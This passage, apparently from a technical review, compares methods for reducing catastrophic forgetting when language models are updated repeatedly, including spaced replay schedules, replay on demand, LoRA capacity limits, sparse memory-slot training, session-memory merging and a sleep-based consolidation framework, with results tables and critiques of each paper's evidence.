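| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16… | 42.3 | −2.6 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10… | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| Reversed, from sparse to dense | 37.2 | −7.8 |

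Retraining on old material at expanding intervals scored 1.6 points higher than retraining at even intervals. Removing the penalty lowered the score by 2.6 points, and storing 50% of the old examples instead of 2% raised it by 3.9. A developer with spare storage would probably gain more from keeping more old examples than from improving the retraining schedule.

Scheduling reviews by step count instead of weight movement lowered the score from 42.5 to 41.3. This drop is a little surprising because the two schedules were fairly similar. If every step moved the weights by the same amount, day 7 would fall at step 168, and in the experiments it fell between about steps 140 and 180.

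FOREVER took 6.9 minutes per pass over the data on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5.6 for mixing old examples into the training data, so the main results do not compare methods at equal compute. The spacing test is better evidence about when to retrain on old material.

### A memory strength for each example

Lu and colleagues give each stored example a memory strength, which starts at 1 and decays during training:

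new strength = old strength × exp(−(base decay + difficulty) / stability)

An example's difficulty increases with the model's loss on it. A review resets the example's strength to 1 and raises its stability, which slows the decay. Suppose an example's strength decays exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per step, falling from 1 to 0.37 after ten steps. If a review then doubles its stability, its strength is 0.61 ten steps later. Weaker examples are more likely to be reviewed. If the probability of review is proportional to 1/strength, an example at 0.37 is about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.61.

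These strengths determine which examples are reviewed again, but not when. The share of old examples in each review falls towards a minimum. A preset formula makes each gap between reviews longer than the last, by a shrinking percentage, so a sudden loss of old knowledge would not bring the next review forward.

The experiments used LoRA on four models with seven to nine billion weights. In a sequence of three tasks (general instructions, school mathematics and competition mathematics), fixed replay raised the average score by 0.5 to 0.7 points over no replay, and MSSR raised it by 1.9 to 2.4. MSSR also scored about a point higher than methods that start replay when loss or accuracy gets worse. All the methods used the same number of optimisation steps. MSSR took 5% more time and 6% more memory than fixed replay.

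In a sequence of 11 tasks, most of the benefit for the earliest task, news classification, came from using any replay at all. Qwen2.5-7B finished with 62.2% accuracy on that task without replay, 76.4% with fixed replay and 78.1% with MSSR. MSSR had a much larger advantage over fixed replay on a set of science questions, with 56.9% accuracy against 43.2%.

In the direct test of spacing, expanding gaps again gave higher accuracy than even ones (78.5% against 76.1%). The paper also reports less forgetting with expanding gaps, but accuracy and forgetting add up to 80.9 in every row, so this isn't separate evidence. Some of the other figures conflict. Average retention with 512 stored examples is 62.1% in one table and 68.7% in another.

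### A review date for each document

FOREVER and MSSR mainly protect skills. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with keeping facts. Its method, Spaced Repetition Training, applies the flashcard algorithm SuperMemo-2 to continued pretraining. Every document, old or new, has its own review date, counted in gradient steps.

Whenever the model trains on a document, the software converts the document's perplexity just before the update into a grade from 0 to 5. A grade below 3 makes the document due again after one step. Successive grades of 3 or higher give a gap of one step, then six, then the previous gap multiplied by an "ease factor", which starts at 2.5. A 5 raises the ease factor by 0.1, a 3 lowers it by 0.14, and a 4 leaves it unchanged, so a document that always gets a 4 has gaps of 1, 6, 15, 38 and 95 steps. Old documents that are due fill up to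 20% of each batch, and new documents that are due fill the rest.

Atreya and colleagues trained two small chat models on changes to Wikipedia, and separately on recent code. Uniform replay had the same 20% limit but picked documents at random. These are the percentages of correct answers after training on Wikipedia, with a general test of school mathematics for the larger model:

| Training | Old Wikipedia questions, TinyLlama 1.1B | Old Wikipedia questions, Llama 3.2 3B | School mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B |
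|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 50.2 | 77.6 |
| New text only | 11.7 | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| Uniform replay | 25.2 | 46.2 | 6.8 |
| Spaced repetition | 49.0 | 51.6 | 76.7 |

Spaced repetition took only 3.5% longer than uniform replay. Another baseline, which always replayed the documents with the highest perplexity, reached 27.4% on TinyLlama's old questions, so choosing difficult documents doesn't by itself explain the result.

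The advantage may not be this large. The questions follow MMLU's four-option format, so guessing should score about 25%. A score of 11.7% suggests that TinyLlama often failed to give a usable answer, regardless of how much it had retained. TinyLlama also got 49.6% of the old questions right when the limit on the share of old text was 20%, but 23.4% when it was 35% and 27.4% when it was 95%. It is hard to see why more old text would halve retention. The mathematics scores come from one training run per method, and Atreya and colleagues have no firm explanation for why uniform replay did worse than no replay.

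The schedule may also have had little effect on which documents were replayed. The old Wikipedia collection has 31,729 documents, and nearly all of them fall due within the first few steps. If a batch had room for 20 of them, one pass would take almost 1,600 steps. A document due again after six steps would rejoin a queue of thousands, from which the algorithm draws at random. Until the scheduled gaps are about as long as a full pass, the result is nearly the same as uniform replay.

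Perplexity is also an imperfect sign of forgetting. A page of serial numbers can have high perplexity even if the model has forgotten nothing, and a fixed grading scale would keep selecting it for retraining.

### Letting old and new text compete

*Replay on Demand* avoids that problem by scoring each passage as the model's current loss minus the loss of a reference model. The reference is the original model for old passages and a specialist model, already trained on the new material until it stopped improving, for new ones. At each step, the software scores twice as many passages as it needs, half of them old, and trains the current model on those with the highest scores.

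Suppose the loss on an old passage has risen from 2.0 to 2.3, giving it a score of 0.3. A new passage with a loss of 2.6, against 2.1 for the specialist, scores 0.5, so the model trains on it first. Once training lowers that loss to 2.2, the new passage scores only 0.1 and the old passage goes first. These scores, rather than a timetable or fixed share, determine when old passages are replayed. Old passages all score zero at the start, so replay is rare at first and rises to between 19% and 32% of training by the end.

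The experiments adapted Nemotron and Qwen3.5 models to legal or German text, using about 12 billion tokens per run. These are results for German:

| Model | Replay share | Loss on German text | Rise in loss on general text | Fall in task accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B | None | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| Nemotron 12B | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| Nemotron 12B | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
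| Nemotron 12B | On demand (24% overall) | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |
| Nemotron 12B | 65%, with twice the tokens | 1.808 | 0.051 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | None | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | On demand (16% overall) | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65%, with twice the tokens | 1.813 | 0.005 | 3.0 |

With replay on demand, Nemotron retained old knowledge about as well as with a fixed 32% replay share and learned German better. Qwen lost more task accuracy with replay on demand than with either fixed share at the same number of tokens. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

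Runs with the same number of training tokens did not use the same amount of compute. Scoring a passage takes roughly a third as much compute as training on it, so scoring two passages for every one used adds about two-thirds to the training compute. Training the specialist takes about as much compute as another full run. The models trained with 65% replay on twice as many tokens are therefore a fairer comparison. They forgot less but learned slightly less German. Using a smaller model to select the batches can reduce the extra compute. A 35-billion-weight Qwen model trained on batches selected by a four-billion-weight one did about as well as it did with a fixed 32% replay share.

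The method's clearest advantage over a fixed mixture is that it replays more of what the model would otherwise forget. On Nemotron, it replayed the kinds of text that the model forgot most without replay at up to 2.1 times their share of the stored data, and replayed well-retained kinds, such as mathematics textbooks, less often.

### How far the comparison with human memory goes

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist, described a forgetting curve that falls steeply soon after learning and then flattens. Reviews slow later forgetting, so the gaps between reviews can grow. FOREVER and MSSR borrow these expanding gaps from review schedules for people, along with the sequence 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, which is measured in days in those schedules. Neither paper assumes that models and people forget in the same way, and Lu and colleagues call the curve a heuristic inspiration.

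There is some evidence that forgetting slows as a model continues training on a new task. Feng and colleagues tracked a model's loss on earlier tasks while it learned a new one. The loss rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps, but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300.

However, a model forgets only when training changes its weights, not because time passes. O'Neill's experiments showed that how quickly it forgets during training depends heavily on the new material. A sequence of gaps that works well for one body of new material may therefore work poorly for another.

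The methods also differ in timing. FOREVER and MSSR concentrate replay early in a task and then widen the gaps between replays, while *Replay on Demand* begins with almost none and adds more later. Both patterns can be reasonable, because the first responds to the rate of forgetting, which can be highest at the start, and the second responds to accumulated forgetting, which can be greatest at the end. The experiments also differ greatly in scale, from a few hundred steps per task to nearly 3,000 large batches. Nobody seems to have compared the two patterns on the same data with equal compute.

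#### Forgetting that reverses before a review

A model can recover some of what it has forgotten before it sees the old material again. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, on 100 news articles in a fixed order. The model took ten gradient steps on each article and went through the whole sequence five times. During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until the model reached about the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. It showed no such recovery when the order of the articles changed on each pass.

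The articles were unrelated and never appeared in the same prompt, so the model could not have used the text of one to predict the next. Yang and colleagues explain the effect with a small simulation in which some weights adapt quickly and others slowly. When training moves to a new article, the fast weights still fit the previous one, and the slow weights shift in a way that makes the two articles' representations more similar. After several passes, the representations form a circle in training order, so training on the last few articles moves the model closer to fitting the first.

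The recovery was stronger in larger models and weaker when the text varied between passes, and it still occurred with 200 articles. For Pythia-1B, the average loss on the next article was 1.03 when the order was fixed and 1.51 when it was shuffled. This difference doesn't show that a fixed order improves retention of all the articles at once, which matters more when people can ask about any of them.

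This work appears to have no direct follow-up. The effect is unlikely to help with a stream of news, which doesn't repeat in a fixed order, but a developer who replays the same archive every month could test whether keeping the same order each time helps. The experiment is also relevant to spaced review, because the model's internal representation of an article changed less with each pass, which suggests that repeated exposure made the representation more resistant to later training.

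### When the old data are missing

Many developers update open models whose original training data are secret. They can replay another model's data instead. *Replay on Demand* used Nemotron's data for Qwen, and even a fixed 17% share cut the fall in task accuracy on German from 10.8 points to 5.2. But the original model has not learned the substitute data as well as its own, so replay can lower the loss on them by teaching the model the substitute text, which doesn't necessarily preserve what it knew before. This may be why replay on demand protected Qwen's reasoning less well than its factual knowledge.

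The model can also write its own replay material. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible request. They collected 100,000 requests this way, assuming they would resemble those in the model's original instruction training. Llama, GPT-4 and a Qwen model each wrote three answers to every request, and the same three models chose the best answer to each.

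Researchers fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% general material. The original model averaged 39.00 on four general benchmarks. After fine-tuning, it averaged 39.21 with the full set of generated material, compared with 35.91 to 38.81 with eight public datasets.

Some of that advantage came from the stronger models' answers. When Llama wrote only one answer to each request, the average was 38.81, the same as with the best public dataset. Choosing the best of three Llama answers raised it to 39.06. The results table doesn't include a model trained on the medical questions alone, so it doesn't show how much forgetting there was to prevent. Generated requests also protect rare facts poorly, since a model may never write about them. A developer who has kept the facts from earlier update rounds would do better to replay those directly.

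### When old facts have become false

Replay can also preserve outdated facts. Suppose a country gets a new president, and 80% of the training examples on the subject name the new one while 20%, from replay, name the old one. If the wording is otherwise the same, the loss is lowest when the model gives the old name a probability of 20%. More training on the same data won't remove this error. Replay in *TiC-LM* made the model worse on PyTorch documentation, probably for a related reason.

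Methods based on detecting forgetting could make this worse because they count a successful correction as forgetting. As the model learns the new president's name, its loss on old articles about the previous one rises. Spaced Repetition Training then schedules those articles sooner, and replay on demand gives them a higher score.

The Wikipedia test by Atreya and colleagues uses old and new versions of the same articles, and its old questions come from the old versions. If an answer has changed, a model that gives the current one is marked wrong on the old question. Some of the apparent gain in retention could therefore be a failure to update.

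A developer can reduce the risk of reteaching outdated or removed information by checking stored material before each round. Atreya and colleagues compared two versions of an article to find new text, and the same comparison can identify the sentences that the new text replaced. The developer can delete the old sentences or add dates to them. Adding dates helps the model learn who was president in 2022 without learning that the same person is president now. The check should also cover deletion requests, since replaying a stored page can teach a model personal details that the developer had already removed.

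## How the choice of weights to update affects retention

Besides using replay to change the training data, a developer can limit which weights the training changes. Leaving most of the weights unchanged reduces the ways an update can damage the model's existing knowledge, but it also reduces the model's capacity to learn new material.

### Low-rank updates

With LoRA's two thin matrices, A and B, added to a frozen weight matrix W₀, a layer turns an input x into

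W₀x + BAx

The rank r is the number of rows in A and of columns in B. If an input is perpendicular to every row of A, then Ax is zero and the layer gives the same output as before. In a layer that takes 4,096 numbers as input, a rank-16 addition leaves the output unchanged for inputs along 4,080 independent directions.

Low rank limits which directions an update can affect, but not how strongly it affects them. When MEMIT writes a single fact, its change to each matrix has rank one, and a few hundred such changes can ruin a model. The limit also weakens if the developer merges each round's update into the weights, because every round can use new directions. Ten merged rank-16 rounds can produce a total change of rank 160, and 256 rounds can reach rank 4,096, which is full rank for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. LoRA may therefore protect a model less over many small rounds than over a few large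 ones, unless the developer lowers the rank for the small rounds.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. Padmanabhan and colleagues found the same trade-off in their tests on new documents. But a model trained with LoRA can still forget a great deal. O'Neill used LoRA for every fact, and the model lost almost everything it had learned from repeated statements. Orthogonal updates barely helped.

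#### How much an adapter can store

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, measured how much text a LoRA adapter can store word for word. They trained adapters of many ranks on two models with eight billion weights. One test used a long text in which random tokens replaced some or all of the words, and the other used a phone book of names and numbers. The fall in loss followed a formula they call the Parametric Memory Law:

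fall in loss = C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

Here ℓ is the length of the text in tokens, and C, α, β and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. The formula explained more than 98% of the variation in every setting. It implies that storing a text twice as long with the same fall in loss takes 2^(β/α) times the rank.

A low average loss doesn't guarantee that the model can recite the text. Suppose a model gives nine tokens of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.99 and the other token 0.3. The average loss is only 0.13, but if a wrong token has a probability of 0.4, a model that always picks the likeliest token will choose it, and the rest of the answer may go wrong too. A probability above 0.5 rules this out, since no rival can then be likelier. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a training method, MemFT, that concentrates on tokens still below 0.5. These are the shares of phone-book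 entries that the models recalled exactly:

| Model and training | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3% | 37.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.5% | 18.7% | 37.8% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one version of MemFT | 1.8% | 34.0% | 70.7% | 100% |

A higher rank clearly helps. But at rank 64, an adapter held only 59.3% of entries after ordinary fine-tuning, while one trained with MemFT held all of them. The law therefore describes how much an adapter stores under a particular training method, which can be far less than it could hold. Xu and colleagues also fitted the law only to runs whose average loss stayed above 0.69, so it covers texts the model had not fully memorised. It has no term for later training, so a developer cannot use it to predict how much of a stored text the model will retain after the next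 update round.

### Training only the slots that a fact uses

Lin and colleagues restricted updates much more finely. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced the feed-forward network in one middle layer with a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer makes four parallel lookups. Each lookup finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and returns a weighted mix of their values.

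Training every slot that the new text uses still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore scores each slot at every training step:

share of this batch's lookups × log[ / (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

This is TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to find the words that set a document apart. The background here is 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. If two slots get the same share of the lookups for a new fact, but 900 background batches use one slot and only four use the other, the rarely used slot scores about 50 times higher. Training then changes only the values in the top-scoring slots and freezes everything else. For single facts, 500 slots, or 0.05% of the table, were enough.

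Lin and colleagues trained models on 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, with 64 paraphrases of each fact in a batch. They measured the damage with NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Weights trained | Fall in NaturalQuestions score, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| All | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. In a second test, the models trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, using synthetic variations of each. All three methods reached about the same accuracy on questions about the passages, but the sparse method again forgot much less.

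The comparison is not quite even because the sparse method used plain gradient descent while the others used AdamW. Each method used the optimizer that worked best for it. When all of them used AdamW, the sparse method still caused less forgetting, but its advantage was smaller. The sparse method also requires a model with a memory layer, which most existing models lack.

The table reports losses of the model's original knowledge. The background counts come from pretraining text and never change, so the score does not steer new facts away from slots that hold facts from earlier rounds. MEMIT has the same limitation. A developer could try to fix it here by adding the lookups from each finished round to the background counts. The main experiments trained the model on each fact or passage as it arrived and did not vary the group size or update interval.

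### When the room runs out

In-cell learning, the method Liu and colleagues used to add six sets of material to a compressed model, shows what can happen when a developer keeps writing into a limited space. The compressed model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, along with a scale that a block of weights shares. A range of values rounds to each code, and the method moves each weight only within its range:

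weight = stored value + M × tanh(s × low-rank addition)

M is the largest change allowed for that weight, and s is a fixed scale. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of its range. Compressing the updated model again produces the released codes, and subtracting the added values removes the update completely.

Forcing an ordinary update into these ranges reduced the damage to predictions on unrelated text in all sixteen runs that converged. The low rank was less useful. Under the same limits, an update that could change each weight independently stored 2.4 to 3.5 times as much as a rank-64 update for the same loss of general ability.

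Liu and colleagues also compared one large round with six smaller ones:

| How the model learned 3,000 facts | Recall of all the facts at the end |
|---|---|
| All at once | 61.2% |
| Six rounds, with replay | 31.0% |
| Six rounds, without replay | about 12% |

After five later rounds, the model kept only 19.3% of its initial recall of the first set without replay, compared with 84.8% with replay. Even with replay, its overall recall was only half of what the single round achieved. Most of that gap probably comes from learning less in the later rounds rather than from forgetting.

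#### Many small rounds or a few large ones

Liu and colleagues describe the decline in learning as a loss of room within the ranges. In four sequences on a model with 1.7 billion weights, the room changed by a nearly constant factor of 0.78 to 0.85 per round. This factor is probably the share that remains after each round, although the paper's abstract calls it the share that each round consumes. The abstract also estimates that the model could store at most 2.3 to 3.4 times the first set. If the first round had consumed 78% of the room, the other 22% would have to hold more than the first round stored to reach that limit.

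At 0.825 per round, a value inside that range, six rounds leave 32% of the room and twelve leave 10%. What this means for group size depends on whether a smaller round uses less room. The table works out two extreme cases for 3,000 facts:

| Schedule | Room left if every round leaves 82.5% | Room left if the cost depends only on the number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds of 1,000 | 56% | 32% |
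| 6 rounds of 500 | 32% | 32% |
| 60 rounds of 50 | 0.001% | 32% |

If each round uses up a fixed amount of the model's capacity for new facts, frequent small rounds exhaust that capacity very quickly. If the amount depends only on the number of facts, grouping them into larger rounds makes no difference. Both columns are extrapolations, because a factor that stays constant from one round to the next doesn't show how it would change with the size of a round. The break-even test for merging rounds applies to this capacity as well as to retention.

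Another of their results favours large rounds. When the number of facts in training grew from 1,000 to 10,000, the amount stored grew about 6.3 times, roughly as the 0.8 power of the number of facts. Under the limit given above, a series of separate rounds could store at most 3.4 times as much as the first round. These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the experiment with up to 10,000 facts, the updates used only about 1% of the available space, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of training, not a shortage of room, limited the amount stored.

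The constant factor may not hold for other models either. In two sequences on a model with eight billion weights, it was lower (0.64 to 0.72) and fell over the rounds. A developer can restore the room by compressing the updated model again, which turns the learned values into new stored values. In five measured cases, compressing again lowered the average score on four general tests by 0.8 points.

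### Merging memories from many sessions

An assistant that remembers its users needs an update after nearly every conversation, which leaves little opportunity to group facts into larger updates. Several recent systems therefore put the updates in a small set of added weights and freeze the base model. Switching off the added weights restores the original model, so the main risk is that a new session will overwrite the memory of earlier ones.

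Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, use a trained encoder to turn each session into a fixed-size block of numbers. After every session, a gate combines the new block with the accumulated memory:

new memory = z × old memory + (1 − z) × new session

A decoder then turns the memory into LoRA matrices for the frozen model. This process needs no gradient steps after deployment, and one update takes 0.043 seconds. If z were fixed, the formula would be the same as in the one-number example of monthly updates, where old targets fade exponentially. But RPMem's gate uses the old memory and the new session to calculate a separate z for each number in the memory.

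Zhao and colleagues compared the gate with simpler rules on PERMA, a benchmark of user preferences that develop over many sessions. These are the percentages of correct answers with Qwen3-8B:

| Rule for combining sessions | One subject area | Several subject areas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gate | 90.9 | 80.2 | 85.5 |
| Average the LoRA matrices | 69.4 | 39.0 | 54.2 |
| Keep only the latest session | 67.7 | 39.4 | 53.6 |
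| Average the memory blocks | 62.4 | 28.6 | 45.5 |
| Keep every session's LoRA matrices side by side | 15.0 | 12.7 | 13.8 |

Averaging the LoRA matrices was hardly better than discarding everything but the latest session. Keeping all the matrices overwrote nothing but did worst, so storing memories separately does not stop them from interfering when the model uses them together. A bad merge can also be worse than no memory. On the noisy version of the questions about several subject areas, the model scored 54.6% without any history, well above its scores with the simpler rules.

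The gate's advantage depends heavily on whether it was trained for the task. On another benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, a gate trained for it scored 45.7%, one trained on PERMA scored 38.1%, and averaging the memory blocks scored 35.3%. The added weights also lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

Zhao and colleagues update the memory after every session in all their main experiments. One benchmark places 10, 70 or 300 turns of conversation between a preference and the question about it. The benchmark tests how long a memory lasts, but not whether updating every fifth session would preserve it better.

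#### Facts that should expire

Remembering everything is not always the aim. A user's profession may stay the same for years, but what the user had for breakfast is out of date by the next day. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, built a LoRA adapter in which facts fade at different rates. The adapter has 32 columns, and each fact trains two of them, which gives 496 possible pairs. Between events, every column shrinks:

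new column = old column × exp(−days elapsed / τ)

A column with a τ of 25 days retains 37% of its strength after 25 days, while one with a τ of 20,000 days retains 99.9%. A small controller determines whether to store each fact, how many training steps to give it, and which τ to use. Another adapter, trained beforehand, outputs "Unknown" when the stored trace is weak. The weights change both when the system stores a fact and as time passes.

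The tests used simulated users, each with about 600 events. PCGrad, a standard method for reducing conflict between gradients, had better retention than the new system but never identified an expired fact. It recalled 82% of the facts that were still valid. With a router that always chose the right columns, the new system recalled 68% of them and correctly answered "Unknown" for 59% of the expired facts.

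The adapter's small size made long-lived facts hard to retain. Two different pairs of columns, chosen at random, overlap about 12% of the time. After ten writes to other random pairs, the chance that neither of a fact's columns has been reused is only about 27%. Each write also resets the τ of its columns, so a long-lived fact, such as someone's job, can end up with the short lifespan set for a fact about lunch. Recall of long-lived facts was only 33%. Adding 32 columns reserved for them raised recall to 70% but doubled the adapter's size.

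Vijayvargiya and Lokesh write facts into the model as they arrive, and their main experiments don't vary the update interval. However, they found that a fact lasted about as long after five writes of 20 steps as after one write of 100 steps, so splitting the training on a single fact may do little harm. Separate rounds on different facts are riskier because each round can overwrite the columns that another uses.

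#### Training from an external store

*MemVerse* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) first saves new material outside the model, as a graph of linked facts. At a set interval of T steps, it generates training examples from the graph and fine-tunes a separate memory model with seven billion weights. The memory model handles each question first, and the system searches the graph if a confidence score is too low.

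On long conversations, the memory model alone raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 11.1 to 36.8. Searching the graph alone raised it to 39.9, and using both raised it to 43.4. On a science benchmark, the memory model took 2.3 seconds per question and the graph took 8.3. Forgetting is easier to repair in this design because the graph still holds the original material, so the next round can include it again. Between rounds, however, the memory model may give an outdated answer with high confidence, and the system would then not search for the correct one.

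The paper's test of "update intervals" varies the amount of stored material used for training, not T. Accuracy on science questions was 74.7% without the memory model, and 75.1%, 75.4%, 75.7% and 75.6% after training on a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the material. The differences are small, and the questions mostly cover general science that the base model had already learned, so the test gives little evidence about how often to train or whether the model retains facts from earlier rounds.

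#### Blocks that update at different intervals

Google's sleep framework updates some weights less often than others. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented it as a way for models to keep integrating new facts while reducing catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, divide a model's feed-forward layers into blocks with different update intervals, such as 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. A slow block adds up its gradients over the interval and then changes once, so a longer interval also means that each update combines more gradients.

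Just before a block changes, the model stops taking new input and "sleeps". The software calculates the block's new weights but does not apply them yet. It adds a small low-rank module to the next slower block and trains only that module, aiming to make the model with the new weights reproduce the outputs of the model before the change. The software then applies the new weights and clears any modules the faster block had accumulated. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model trains on text it has generated.

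Behrouz and colleagues tested different schedules on answering questions about long documents and finding facts hidden in long texts. Adding consolidation stages improved the results, while updating the slowest block more often made them worse. This supports a longer interval for knowledge that should last. But the tests use text the model has recently read, so they don't measure whether it keeps facts through months of updates. The interval and the group size also change together, so either could explain the results.

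In another test, the model was trained on two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With three consolidation stages, it translated them almost as well as when it was trained on each separately. The test of factual learning used a single training run on 200 passages, so it does not measure retention across rounds. The full system answered 46.2% of the questions, versus 32.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Without dreaming it answered 36.2%, so most of the gain came from the text generated during dreaming.

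Even if the old weights are frozen, a new module can change old answers if the model uses it for old questions. Adding modules also shifts the capacity problem to the slowest block. Faster blocks can clear their modules after passing on what they hold, but the slowest block has no slower block to pass its contents to. Behrouz and colleagues suggest reserving the extra weights in advance and activating them as needed, but a model that keeps learning will eventually use them up.
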